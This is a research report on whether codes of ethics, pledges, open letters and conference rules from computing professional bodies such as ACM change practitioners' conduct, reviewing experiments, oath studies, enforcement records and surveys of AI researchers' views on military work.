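# Do Statements by Professional Societies Change Research and Deployment Norms in Computing?

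## What professional bodies issue, and what would count as an effect

Professional societies are membership organisations for people in one discipline or occupation. In computing, they publish codes of ethics, advise governments and run many of the conferences where researchers present new work. Researchers also write open letters and sign pledges outside the societies. This report counts codes of ethics, policy advice, open letters and pledges as statements, meaning public positions taken by a professional body or a group of researchers on how people in the field, or those who employ and govern them, should behave.

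Whether such statements change conduct is an empirical question without an obvious answer. Professionals care what their colleagues think of them, and a society is well placed to tell them. But hardly anyone in computing needs a society's approval to work, signing a statement takes a minute, and most people who sign one probably agreed with it before they read it. A field can also change its habits before anyone writes them into a code, which then looks influential although it only describes what people were already doing.

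### The bodies and what they can take away

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the largest scientific and educational society in computing. It had 103,009 members in the 2025 financial year, with 37 special interest groups and 250 conferences and workshops a year, according to *New role* (Crick, 2026). IEEE covers electrical and electronic engineering as well as computing, and its predecessor adopted principles of professional conduct in 1912, according to *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. In machine learning, the conferences NeurIPS and ICML matter at least as much as any society. The Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation runs NeurIPS, and the International Machine Learning Society runs ICML. Researchers mostly deal with these two organizations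 when they submit papers, so the organizations' influence comes from accepting and rejecting papers rather than from membership.

None of these bodies can stop anyone from writing software. A programmer who loses ACM membership can keep working for the same employer, whereas a doctor who loses a licence can no longer practise. In the United States, only 6.4% of people in computer and mathematical occupations held a licence in 2025, compared with 59.8% in legal occupations and 71.3% of healthcare practitioners, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*.

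According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018), Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998. The state's licensing board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society for help with an exam, but ACM's Council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society that it thought had become too closely tied to licensing. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, gave two reasons for opposing licensing. Candidates would have to pass tests in subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and the public would see a licence as an assurance of reliable software, which the field did not yet know how to give.

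A national exam for software engineers opened in 2013. It drew 81 candidates in five sittings, and NCEES, the body that runs engineering licence exams, decided to drop it after April 2019. The exam might well have failed even without ACM's opposition. Müller notes that the American electrical and telephone industries had already won an exemption from the rule that engineers hold a licence, and few people in computing have ever needed one.

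Membership is also voluntary, and most practitioners don't join. More than half of ACM's members live outside the United States, so fewer than 51,600 live in the country. 6.7 million Americans work in computer and mathematical occupations, and ACM's U.S. members would make up less than 1% of that workforce even if all of them held such jobs.

### From threats to commitment: the ACM code

ACM's archive lists four versions of its code, from 1966, 1972, 1992 and 2018. The early work owed much to Donn Parker of SRI International, a research institute in California, who collected cases of computer misuse in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* quotes Parker's remark that people entering the computer centre "left their ethics at the door". The 1966 text offered guidelines, and the 1972 code listed violations for which ACM could impose sanctions.

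Codes of ethics have had purposes besides changing conduct. In *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*, an article on the 1992 code, Anderson, Johnson and colleagues observed that associations had historically used codes to establish their status as a profession or to persuade the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. A code can serve these purposes without changing how members behave.

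The threats did not work well. According to Kremer's summary of the same article in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, ACM and other societies had trouble running ethics reviews and came to think that self-regulation depends mostly on members' agreement and commitment. In 1992 ACM therefore replaced specific rules with 24 statements of personal responsibility, meant first as a guide to decisions and only ["secondarily"](S20) as a basis for judging complaints.

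The ACM (2018) version keeps that order. Its preamble describes the code as a guide for all computing professionals and "additionally" as a basis for remediation. ACM's president at the time called the code "a contract among ourselves as professionals".

A complaint against a member goes to the chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. Under the 2022 text of ACM's enforcement procedure, the chair can dismiss the complaint, offer the member a settlement or open a preliminary inquiry, which ACM tries to finish within six months. If the chair finds a violation and the member contests the penalty, the Council holds a hearing, unless the member accepts an offer of a panel of three Council members. The Council decides by secret ballot whether the violation more likely than not occurred. Any decision needs the votes of three-fourths of all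 Council members, currently 12 of 16. An ACM appeals committee now decides appeals, which used to go to ACM's president.

The mildest penalty is a letter of admonishment and the most severe is expulsion. Between them are suspension and bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM. The chair and the chief executive can decline any complaint, for instance because another organisation has a more substantial interest in it. A dispute between an engineer and an employer over a product could easily be declined for that reason.

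Few cases get that far. In 2023 Communications of the ACM reported that ACM received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. It received about 100 a year about publications. Complaints under the code therefore amount to at most about one a year for every ten thousand members. The rate could be this low because members behave very well or because few violations are reported, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

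In June 2021, the ACM Council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM, investigators found that Li had leaked reviewers' names and scores to a student and had the student draft comments for reviewers to post. ACM also barred Li from its activities and from publishing in its venues until 2036. For an academic, fifteen years without ACM publications is surely a worse penalty than losing membership. The offence was against peer review, which ACM and IEEE run themselves, and did not concern the effects of a company's software on the public.

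### Five instruments

Professional bodies and researchers use five main instruments, which differ in whom they bind and in what a breach costs.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Members of the society | Expulsion or a publishing ban at most, and seldom anything |
| Policy position | Nobody; it is advice to governments or industry | Nothing |
| Open letter | Nobody; signers usually ask others to act | Embarrassment at most |
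| Pledge | The signers, through their own promise | Reputation, if anyone checks |
| Conference or journal rule | Everyone who submits or attends | Rejection, retraction or a ban |

Members of ACM and IEEE promise to follow their society's code. Policy positions come from specialist committees. For example, ACM (2025) sent its members a European committee's recommendations on greener data centres. The 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention, bound no organisation, regardless of who signed it.

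Conference and journal rules work differently because people must meet them before they can publish or attend. They reach even people who never joined a society and never agreed with the rule. ACM combined the two instruments when it enforced its code by barring Li from its conferences and journals.

### What a norm is

Societies often hope to set norms, so the word needs a testable definition. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) says a social norm exists when people prefer to conform on condition that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others in their group conform. The normative expectation is that enough others think they ought to conform, and may punish them if they do not. An engineer who would refuse to work on weapons whatever colleagues did or thought is acting on a moral conviction, and a change in the norm would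 not change that engineer's behavior.

If two research groups must each decide whether to publish a dangerous piece of software, and there is no norm against it, a group does best by publishing alone and taking the credit, and worst by holding back alone. Each group is better off publishing whatever the other does, so both publish, although both would prefer that neither had. In Bicchieri's analysis, a norm changes these incentives. Disapproval makes publishing alone a poor choice, and mutual restraint becomes the best outcome for each group. But a group that expects the other to publish still does better by publishing too. The norm therefore makes restraint stable once each group expects it of the other, but does not ensure that they will expect it.

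A statement could change conduct without changing anyone's private opinion. Suppose most researchers in a field privately dislike a kind of contract, but each takes the others' silence for approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A letter with several hundred signatures would correct the mistake by showing researchers that many of their colleagues dislike the contracts too. Bicchieri expects conduct to follow this new belief about colleagues, because studies regularly find that what people think their group approves of predicts their behaviour better than their private views do.

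Bicchieri describes a double credibility problem. People must believe what they are told about their colleagues' opinions, and they must also believe that those colleagues will change their behavior. Names on an open letter help with the first belief. A pledge does more to support the second, and a rule with a penalty probably does more still.

Some evidence for the split between opinion and expectation comes from outside computing. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reported that people saw more public support for same-sex marriage after the ruling. Their personal attitudes did not change, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). In a separate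 controlled experiment, however, attitudes also shifted when the researchers presented a favourable ruling as likely. The study makes the mechanism plausible, but the size of any effect in computing is unknown, because a supreme court has far more authority than a computing society and a change in perceptions may not change conduct.

### Where an effect could appear, and how it could get there

A statement can affect what members do, what funders and companies pay for and deploy, and what governments decide. A change in one of these may not lead to a change in the others. For example, if fifty researchers turn down a project because of a statement and the employer hires fifty others, the statement has changed members' conduct but not deployment. Such replacement is the main reason to assess the three outcomes separately.

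A statement can reach these outcomes by four routes, and each would leave different traces.

- **Informing.** People learn of a risk or a duty that they did not know about. If this is how a code works, those who have read it should decide differently from those who have not.
- **Coordinating.** People who would hold back if others did learn that others will. Here the text has to be public, and the number and standing of the signers should matter more than the wording.
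- **Setting an entry condition or sanction.** People comply because they want to publish, attend or keep a certificate. Behaviour should shift when the rule takes effect, and mainly where the rule applies.
- **Lending authority to policymakers.** Officials use a society's expertise to design a policy or defend it. The traces are in hearings, drafts and votes, and members' own conduct may not change at all.

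### How large is the effect?

The share of signers who keep a promise can overstate the promise's effect. Suppose 1,000 researchers sign a promise to avoid some kind of work, and five years later 60% of them have avoided it. If 55% would have avoided it anyway, the effect of the promise is 5 percentage points, or 50 people. The 55% is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the promise. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same person cannot both sign and not sign.

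Comparing researchers who signed a letter with those who did not can overstate its effect, because people who already disliked the work may be more likely to sign. Suppose 60% of signers avoided the work, 55% would have avoided it without the letter, and only 20% of non-signers avoided it. Signing appears to add 40 percentage points, but 35 of those come from selection. The same comparison can also hide part of the letter's effect, because if the letter changed the minds of people who never signed it, the gap between the groups would narrow.

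Comparing signers with their own past can mislead if the change began before the statement. Suppose 40% of signers were avoiding the work five years before the promise, 55% when they signed, and 60% five years later. The share rose 20 points over the decade, but 15 of those points came before the signing. The trend may even have led to the promise.

Each kind of evidence handles only some of these problems well. Experiments that randomly assign people to read a code or sign a promise remove selection, but they usually observe one small or hypothetical decision soon afterwards, not a career. Surveys can establish whether practitioners know a code and would accept its demands, but not what they would do under pressure from an employer. Records of what signers later worked on capture real conduct with real stakes, but they do not remove selection.

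Because a rule takes effect on a known date, counts of a practice before and after it can show whether a trend had already begun. But these counts are easy to over-interpret. Counting the papers that include an ethics paragraph doesn't tell a conference whether any author did different research.

Government decisions often have to be studied as single cases, using process tracing, which means checking the records for each step between the supposed cause and the outcome. Researchers look for evidence that officials read the letter and that the draft then changed in the direction the signers wanted. Even a full record can mislead, because officials like to cite experts in support of decisions they have already made. Historians also tend to write about statements that were followed by some change, so their success stories are poor evidence of how often statements fail.

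## Experiments on codes of ethics and signed promises

ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions, but for decades nobody seems to have tested whether reading it changes developers' decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill ran what they believed was the first such test in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They randomly assigned 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to see the code or not, and found no significant difference between the groups' decisions. Critics of ethical principles have since cited the result as evidence that codes do not work, but the experiment was too small to show that.

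### The ACM code experiment

The students came from a third-year course and received extra credit. The professionals worked in the United States and had at least five years' experience. Everyone read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

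Each participant then made 11 decisions about short written scenarios, called vignettes. The researchers took most of the vignettes from questions that developers had posted on an online forum, because colleagues they had first asked about their own dilemmas struggled to remember any or seemed uncomfortable discussing them. Each vignette offered two actions and an "unsure" option.

One scenario resembled the dispute between Waymo and Uber, in which an engineer took self-driving car code home from Waymo and then left to work for Uber. Participants could either download data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home or stay later at work. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics chose to stay at work, as did 47 of the 56 who did not see it, or 84% of each group. Because most professionals chose the cautious option even without seeing the code of ethics, it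 had little room to improve decisions in this scenario.

None of the 11 vignettes showed a statistically significant difference, among students or among professionals. The researchers also logged the students' visits to the page with the full code. Two students had neither visited that page nor spent thirty seconds on the company description, and excluding them did not change the result.

A null result from 105 professionals does not rule out a real effect. On the vignette about collecting user data, 31% of the professionals who saw the code chose option A (15 of 49), against 39% of those who did not see it (22 of 56). (The published table labels the answers only A and B.) The difference is about 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 27-point fall to a 10-point rise. The students' answers differed in the same direction, and pooling them with the professionals gives a difference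 of about 12 points, plus or minus 14.

Given the experiment's results, reading the code once is unlikely to change 40 of every 100 decisions on that vignette, but it might well change 10. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably would take about 350 people in each group.

The largest gap among professionals appeared on a vignette about intellectual property. Of the 49 who saw the code, 35 chose option A, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it, a difference of 21 percentage points. That gap would be statistically significant on its own, but with 11 vignettes and two groups of participants, about one such gap should appear by chance, and the researchers corrected for this. The students showed almost no gap on the same vignette, so the professionals' result is probably noise.

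Both the treatment and control groups learned that their new employer cared about ethics, and 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code. The experiment therefore measured what the code's text adds to an employer's general assurance. It tested whether the code informs people, but not whether a public code helps them coordinate, because each participant answered alone, with no colleagues to observe.

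### The Volkswagen vignette

Another vignette resembled "Dieselgate", the scandal over Volkswagen diesel cars whose software kept emissions within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Participants had to say whether they would write test-evading software. Roughly four in ten professionals seem to have said yes, whether or not they saw the code of ethics (21 of the 49 who saw it and 21 of the 56 who did not). The table does not clearly label which option meant writing the software, but the student figures add up only if it was option A.

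After the vignettes, the researchers asked whether participants had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned Dieselgate, and none of them had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw the parallels between their own choices and notorious cases.

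This is a reasonable idea, but the finding is only a correlation, because the study did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen. Students who follow such news may already be more scrupulous, or may have realised that the vignette was a test of their ethics. The question also came after the decisions, so students who had just refused may have been more likely to mention the scandal. A proper test would tell a random half of the participants about Volkswagen before they decided.

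### Later experiments in computing

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the ACM experiment. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is the nearest thing to a larger trial. The researchers had about 400 AI engineers build algorithms to predict people's performance in maths. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness and technical knowledge of AI ethics, and measured bias in 8.2 million predictions. This design has a large advantage over vignettes because it tests what engineers built instead of what they said they would do.

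Most of the bias came from biased training data. Engineers with better data also worked harder, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the data's benefit. The researchers found no evidence that engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. For this kind of harm, the materials an employer supplies may therefore matter more than engineers' attitudes, which a code of ethics mostly addresses.

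Developers now also write ethical instructions for software. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 files that configure AI coding agents, drawn from 8,893 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files. Most of these statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy or reliability. They mainly protected developers and maintainers, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. Whether agents follow the instructions is untested. This should be easier to test with agents than with people, because the same agent can do the same task with and without the instruction.

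### What company codes add

The ACM experiment was modelled on *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (Cleek and Leonard, 1998), which surveyed 150 business students and concluded that company codes did not influence their decisions. Company codes have a much longer research record than computing codes. They also differ in that the employer that writes the code can dismiss people who ignore it.

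*The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, by Kaptein and Schwartz, reviews 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% found that codes had a clear positive effect, 16% found a weak positive effect, a third found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm. The studies measured very different things, so these percentages are not the odds that a code will work. Most studies asked people for their impressions, and only five were laboratory experiments.

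When researchers asked managers or staff whether their code worked, the answers tended to be favourable. In one survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their company's code. Studies of students had more negative results, perhaps because many tested decisions made straight after a single reading, as the ACM experiment did. Kaptein and Schwartz think such tests oversimplify how codes work, since a company may need years to make a code part of its routine.

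Only four studies used more or less objective records. One compared civil actions by federal agencies against 485 American manufacturers and found a slight but non-significant difference in favour of companies with codes. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because companies that expect legal trouble have an extra reason to adopt a code. Another study, which Kaptein co-wrote, followed Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport and recorded a 25% fall in damage to company vehicles within six months of a new code. This study measured real conduct, but in only one organisation, and damage might have fallen anyway.

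The results are more consistent on enforcement. Laczniak and Inderrieden gave students a simulated tray of office paperwork in 1987 and found that a code made a difference only when it came with sanctions. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that pooled earlier studies, reported positive effects both for codes and for supports such as enforcement and backing from top management. *Good apples in good barrels* cites pooled evidence that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, but warns that this evidence comes from few studies. Penalties seem to help, but these results don't show that codes never work without them.

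Companies support their codes with more than penalties. *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) distinguished between whether a company has a code, the code's content, how often and how well managers communicate it, and whether senior and local managers embed it in the organisation. Together, these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in the unethical behaviour that respondents had observed. A professional society controls the content of its code and can publicise it, but has no local managers to embed it in workplaces.

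*Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001) compared corporate and professional codes directly. People in organisations with a corporate code perceived less wrongdoing, but professional codes were not associated with perceived wrongdoing or with people's readiness to report it. This evidence is correlational and based on perceptions, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have codes. Still, the results are consistent with the findings on enforcement, and they are discouraging for ACM, which seldom enforces its code.

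### Does a promise work better than a text?

Someone who takes an oath promises to follow a rule as well as reading it. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task and then reported their income. The researchers taxed the reported amount at 35% and gave the tax to the Red Cross, so participants could keep more money by underreporting. A control group did the same task and reported their income without taking an oath.

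On average, people paid tax on 82.3% of their income without an oath and on 86.2% with one. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number tested. The table shows a selection.

| What participants promised or acknowledged | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
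| To be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| That the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| That 89% of people in similar studies had been honest | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| To be honest in order to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The oath that named the exact behaviour worked best, cutting the share of tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Appeals to trust, empathy or good character had little effect. If the same holds for professional codes, a clause such as "do not collect location data without consent" should work better than one about respecting privacy. ACM's 1992 code moved towards general statements instead. The evidence on wording is not strong, though, because none of the 20 elaborate oaths beat the plain promise of honest information by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons.

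The ACM experiment could not reliably have detected an effect several times as large as the average gain of 3.9 points. The control groups also differed, since people without an oath in the tax game read nothing about honesty, whereas all of McNamara and colleagues' participants learned that ethics mattered to their employer. Some of the oath's effect may come from the reminder about honesty rather than the promise. Zickfeld and colleagues cannot separate the two because they did not test the same words without a promise.

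Other experiments also found a modest effect. Zickfeld and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 124 results, which put it at 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reported 0.13 across its own experiments, though in one of them the oath made people less honest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, 41% of messages were dishonest when participants were offered a truth-telling oath, compared with 56% without the offer, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = .070).

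All of these experiments measured conduct within minutes of the promise. Even within the tax game, people who took the oath just before reporting their income complied slightly more (87.4%) than those who took it earlier, before the sorting task (85.0%). A researcher who signs a pledge must keep it for years, through changes of job and funding, and these experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain after that long.

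### The Dutch bankers' oath

Since 2013, senior executives and board members in Dutch finance have had to swear an oath of integrity, which the government later extended to staff who deal with clients. Breaking it can lead to disciplinary proceedings. Yet two thirds of the finance staff who swore it did not feel bound by it, according to research described in DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016).

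In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained auditors to present 201 Dutch financial advisers with a conflict between the client's interests and the bank's. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor referred directly to the oath. Because the law requires everyone in the sector to swear it, the study measures the effect of a reminder and cannot show what the oath achieves when nobody mentions it. The study is better evidence about professional conduct than a tax game, because the advisers were at work and did not know about the experiment. It also suggests that a promise can influence people who have stopped thinking about it, if someone reminds them.

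### The retracted signing study

In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman made a much stronger claim, that people are more honest when they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment on 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Anyone who read about signed promises in the 2010s probably came across this claim, and governments worked to apply it.

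*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported that signing first did not reduce dishonesty in any of six new studies with 5,794 participants, including a direct repeat of the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. All five original authors joined the paper. It also reported that the two groups of customers in the insurance experiment had differed before the experiment began. Customers who signed at the bottom had already driven about 75,000 miles on average, and those who signed at the top about 60,000, a gap that random assignment should not have produced in so large a sample.

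Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, later published an analysis questioning the field data. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, according to a note by Mazar on the website Many Co-Authors (2023).

The retraction removes a claim about where to sign. Kristal and colleagues say they are not judging oaths or honour codes in general, and Zickfeld and colleagues' comparison of an oath with no oath does not depend on the old data. Mazar and Ariely also took part in the oath study, but Zickfeld alone handled its data and analysis. The affair is mainly a reason to distrust large effects from small experiments on honesty, including any future finding that a code of ethics greatly changes its readers' behaviour.

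### Expectations about other people

The codes and oaths in these experiments targeted individuals. A public statement might instead change what people believe about each other, as the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling did in Tankard and Paluck's survey.

Perceptions shifted quickly among both liberals and conservatives. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article by one of the researchers in Behavioral Scientist, puts the shift at twice the rise in personal support for same-sex marriage over the previous 15 years. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that week could have contributed, but the experiment in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* also found a shift in perceived norms.

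The tax game is weak evidence on whether such perceptions change conduct. An oath that mentioned other people's honesty increased compliance compared with no oath, but did not clearly increase it more than the plain promise did. However, the players were anonymous strangers with no reason to care what the others thought of them, whereas researchers in a small field review each other's papers and hire each other's students. A good experiment for computing, which nobody seems to have run, would tell a random half of a conference's members how many colleagues support a code, then compare their conduct with the other half's.

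### Are ethical principles useless?

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks the professional and legal accountability that gives medical principles their force. The AI ethics researcher Thilo Hagendorff similarly criticizes AI guidelines for lacking enforcement, and the media scholar Luke Munn calls AI principles useless.

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites McNamara and colleagues' result as evidence against principles, and also draws on interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups. Staff sometimes worried about ethical issues but had no clear way of dealing with them during development. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) similarly argues that codes often give too little practical guidance to affect daily decisions, which leaves room for "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to deflect criticism.

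The philosopher John Ladd argued in 1985 that the people who most need a code will ignore it, and that good people already know what they ought to do. This is a strong argument against expecting a code to inform anyone, but it does not account for people who know what is right and would like support in doing it. Software engineers at Volkswagen, for example, did not need a code to know that something was wrong. According to McNamara and colleagues, they complained to management about the emissions software but did not go to the authorities.

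Defenders of codes say that a code gives employees grounds to refuse unethical orders. A 1982 experiment by Ford and colleagues, which Kaptein and Schwartz describe, comes close to testing this. Participants imagined a boss who had made a large error in a report and wanted them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some learned that the company's code promised amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior, and the others that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%.

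Kaptein and Schwartz object that this shows only that a manager has more influence than a code. They are right, but a code that gives people grounds to refuse has to work against a manager's wishes. A computing society is in an even weaker position because it cannot promise amnesty on an employer's behalf. The Dutch bankers' oath had more effect, possibly because a client mentioned it and the adviser did not have to defy anyone.

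Codes can also shape teaching. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved a separate code for software engineers, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, as the standard for both teaching and practising software engineering. A course that returns to a code over several months might have effects that a single reading does not, but the ACM experiment did not test this. Despite the null result, Murphy-Hill called keeping a robust code up to date "an admirable thing" in NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, and asked what else the profession could do.

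The remaining defence is that codes without penalties can supply the wording, and perhaps the legitimacy, for later rules that have them. This is compatible with almost everything the critics say, since they too think that enforcement matters. A code might therefore deserve some credit for changes years later, when a conference or an employer starts to enforce what the code only recommended.

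## Surveys of what computing professionals know and accept

Most participants in the ACM experiment had not heard of ACM's code before the study, so it could not have guided them until then. Of the 105 professionals, 51 knew of ACM and 39 (37% of the group) knew it had a code. Of the 63 students, 29 knew of ACM and 24 (38%) knew of its code. Most people who knew of ACM also knew of its code, so the main obstacle was that about half of each group had not heard of ACM.

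Little more than a third of the 105 professionals knew that this code existed, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Most of the respondents were over 40, so inexperience does not explain the low figure. The figure does not measure how many knew what the code requires. Yet almost everyone agreed with the general idea of a code, and 100 of the 105 told McNamara and colleagues that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

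### Awareness since 2018

No later survey seems to have asked how many developers know the ACM code. Even *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, which drew on 217 software practitioners, covered their ethical concerns and their ability to act on them, but not their knowledge of codes.

There is more evidence about AI ethics in general. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, but in later studies even people with no responsibility for them could explain why they were important. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

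Professional societies get little credit for practitioners' awareness of the subject. Practitioners in Britain and the United States often first learned about it through company policies and public debate. Europeans often mentioned the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Australians mentioned their government's AI principles. Deng and colleagues do not list societies' codes among the influences. Privacy was the top concern in the four surveys that compared concerns, and some of the strongest laws also protect it. A society's code may still have influenced the people who wrote the company policies, but interviews with developers would probably miss that influence.

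Awareness of ethical principles is also more common than training in them. For *Computing Students’ Perceptions of Ethical Principles in AI and Curricular Coverage*, Kipman, Marques and Canedo surveyed 56 students at the University of Brasília. The students overwhelmingly rated ethical principles as important, but many had never taken a dedicated course on them. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners who recognise these values often lack the knowledge to apply them or put other things first in their daily work.

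### Military work: the answer depends on the project

The best survey of AI researchers' views on military work dates from September and October 2019 and was reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). The team contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent considered two of three military applications and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on them. A majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but very few strongly opposed work on logistics.

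The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed people with AI skills at American companies. The survey, reported in Aiken, Kagan and Page's *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), received 160 responses to about 4,000 emails, a rate of 4%. Of the respondents, 38% felt positive about AI projects with Defense Department funding, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

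Aiken and colleagues then randomly assigned respondents to read about one of five projects that their employer might bid for. Eighteen of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States were willing to work on it, compared with 8 of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. The groups are tiny, but chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

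RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. Executive Gov (2022) reported that at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. RAND asked about comfort, whereas CSET had asked about willingness to do the work, and an engineer can be uncomfortable with a project but still work on it. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* notes the difference between the questions and gives RAND's response rate as 1.1%.

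| Survey | Project described | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly oppose others working on it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% strongly oppose |
| Zhang and colleagues | Military logistics | 6% strongly oppose |
| Aiken and colleagues | Weather prediction for US disaster relief | 86% willing to work on it |
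| Aiken and colleagues | Weather prediction for global disaster relief | 81% willing |
| Aiken and colleagues | Headsets for US soldiers in battle | 42% willing |
| RAND, according to CSET | Lethal force by AI without supervision | 71% uncomfortable |

The 58% figure and CSET's finding that less than a quarter were negative can be quoted for opposite conclusions about whether AI workers reject military contracts, because they come from different survey questions. Most researchers in Zhang and colleagues' sample already opposed autonomous weapons and would have agreed with a statement against them, but a statement against all military work would have had much less support.

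Low response rates make the exact percentages doubtful. Zhang and colleagues' respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had fewer citations. CSET tested an invitation that did not mention defence and got about the same response rate, which is some evidence that the topic did not drive people away. Non-respondents may still have held different views.

These surveys have few successors, and nobody appears to have asked AI researchers the 2019 questions again. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes CSET's survey as the only contemporary study of how far ethics affects AI companies' willingness to work with the Defense Department. More recent surveys have questioned other groups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026)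 covers national security practitioners. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) describes a poll of 1,976 American adults, 79% of whom said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

### Would they resign?

Zhang and colleagues asked the researchers who opposed each application what they would do if their own organisation took it up. For lethal autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid the project, and 42%, or 31% of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to. If none of the researchers who didn't respond to the survey would do the same, the share would fall to about 5% of those contacted. The true share is probably between 5% and 31%, though these figures reflect only what researchers say they would do.

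CSET's respondents were more cautious. Their most common response to the battlefield projects was to avoid working on them, and resigning was among the least common choices across all the projects. The results may differ because headsets for soldiers are less objectionable than autonomous weapons, or because the two samples differed.

Google's experience with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to detect objects in images, suggests that what people say in surveys can differ widely from what they do. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against Google's involvement in 2018, but Aiken and colleagues report only that "several" resigned. The comparison is a little unfair to the signers because Maven was not an autonomous weapon, the survey answer included people who would only threaten to leave, and Google decided not to renew the contract, so most objectors got what they wanted without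 resigning.

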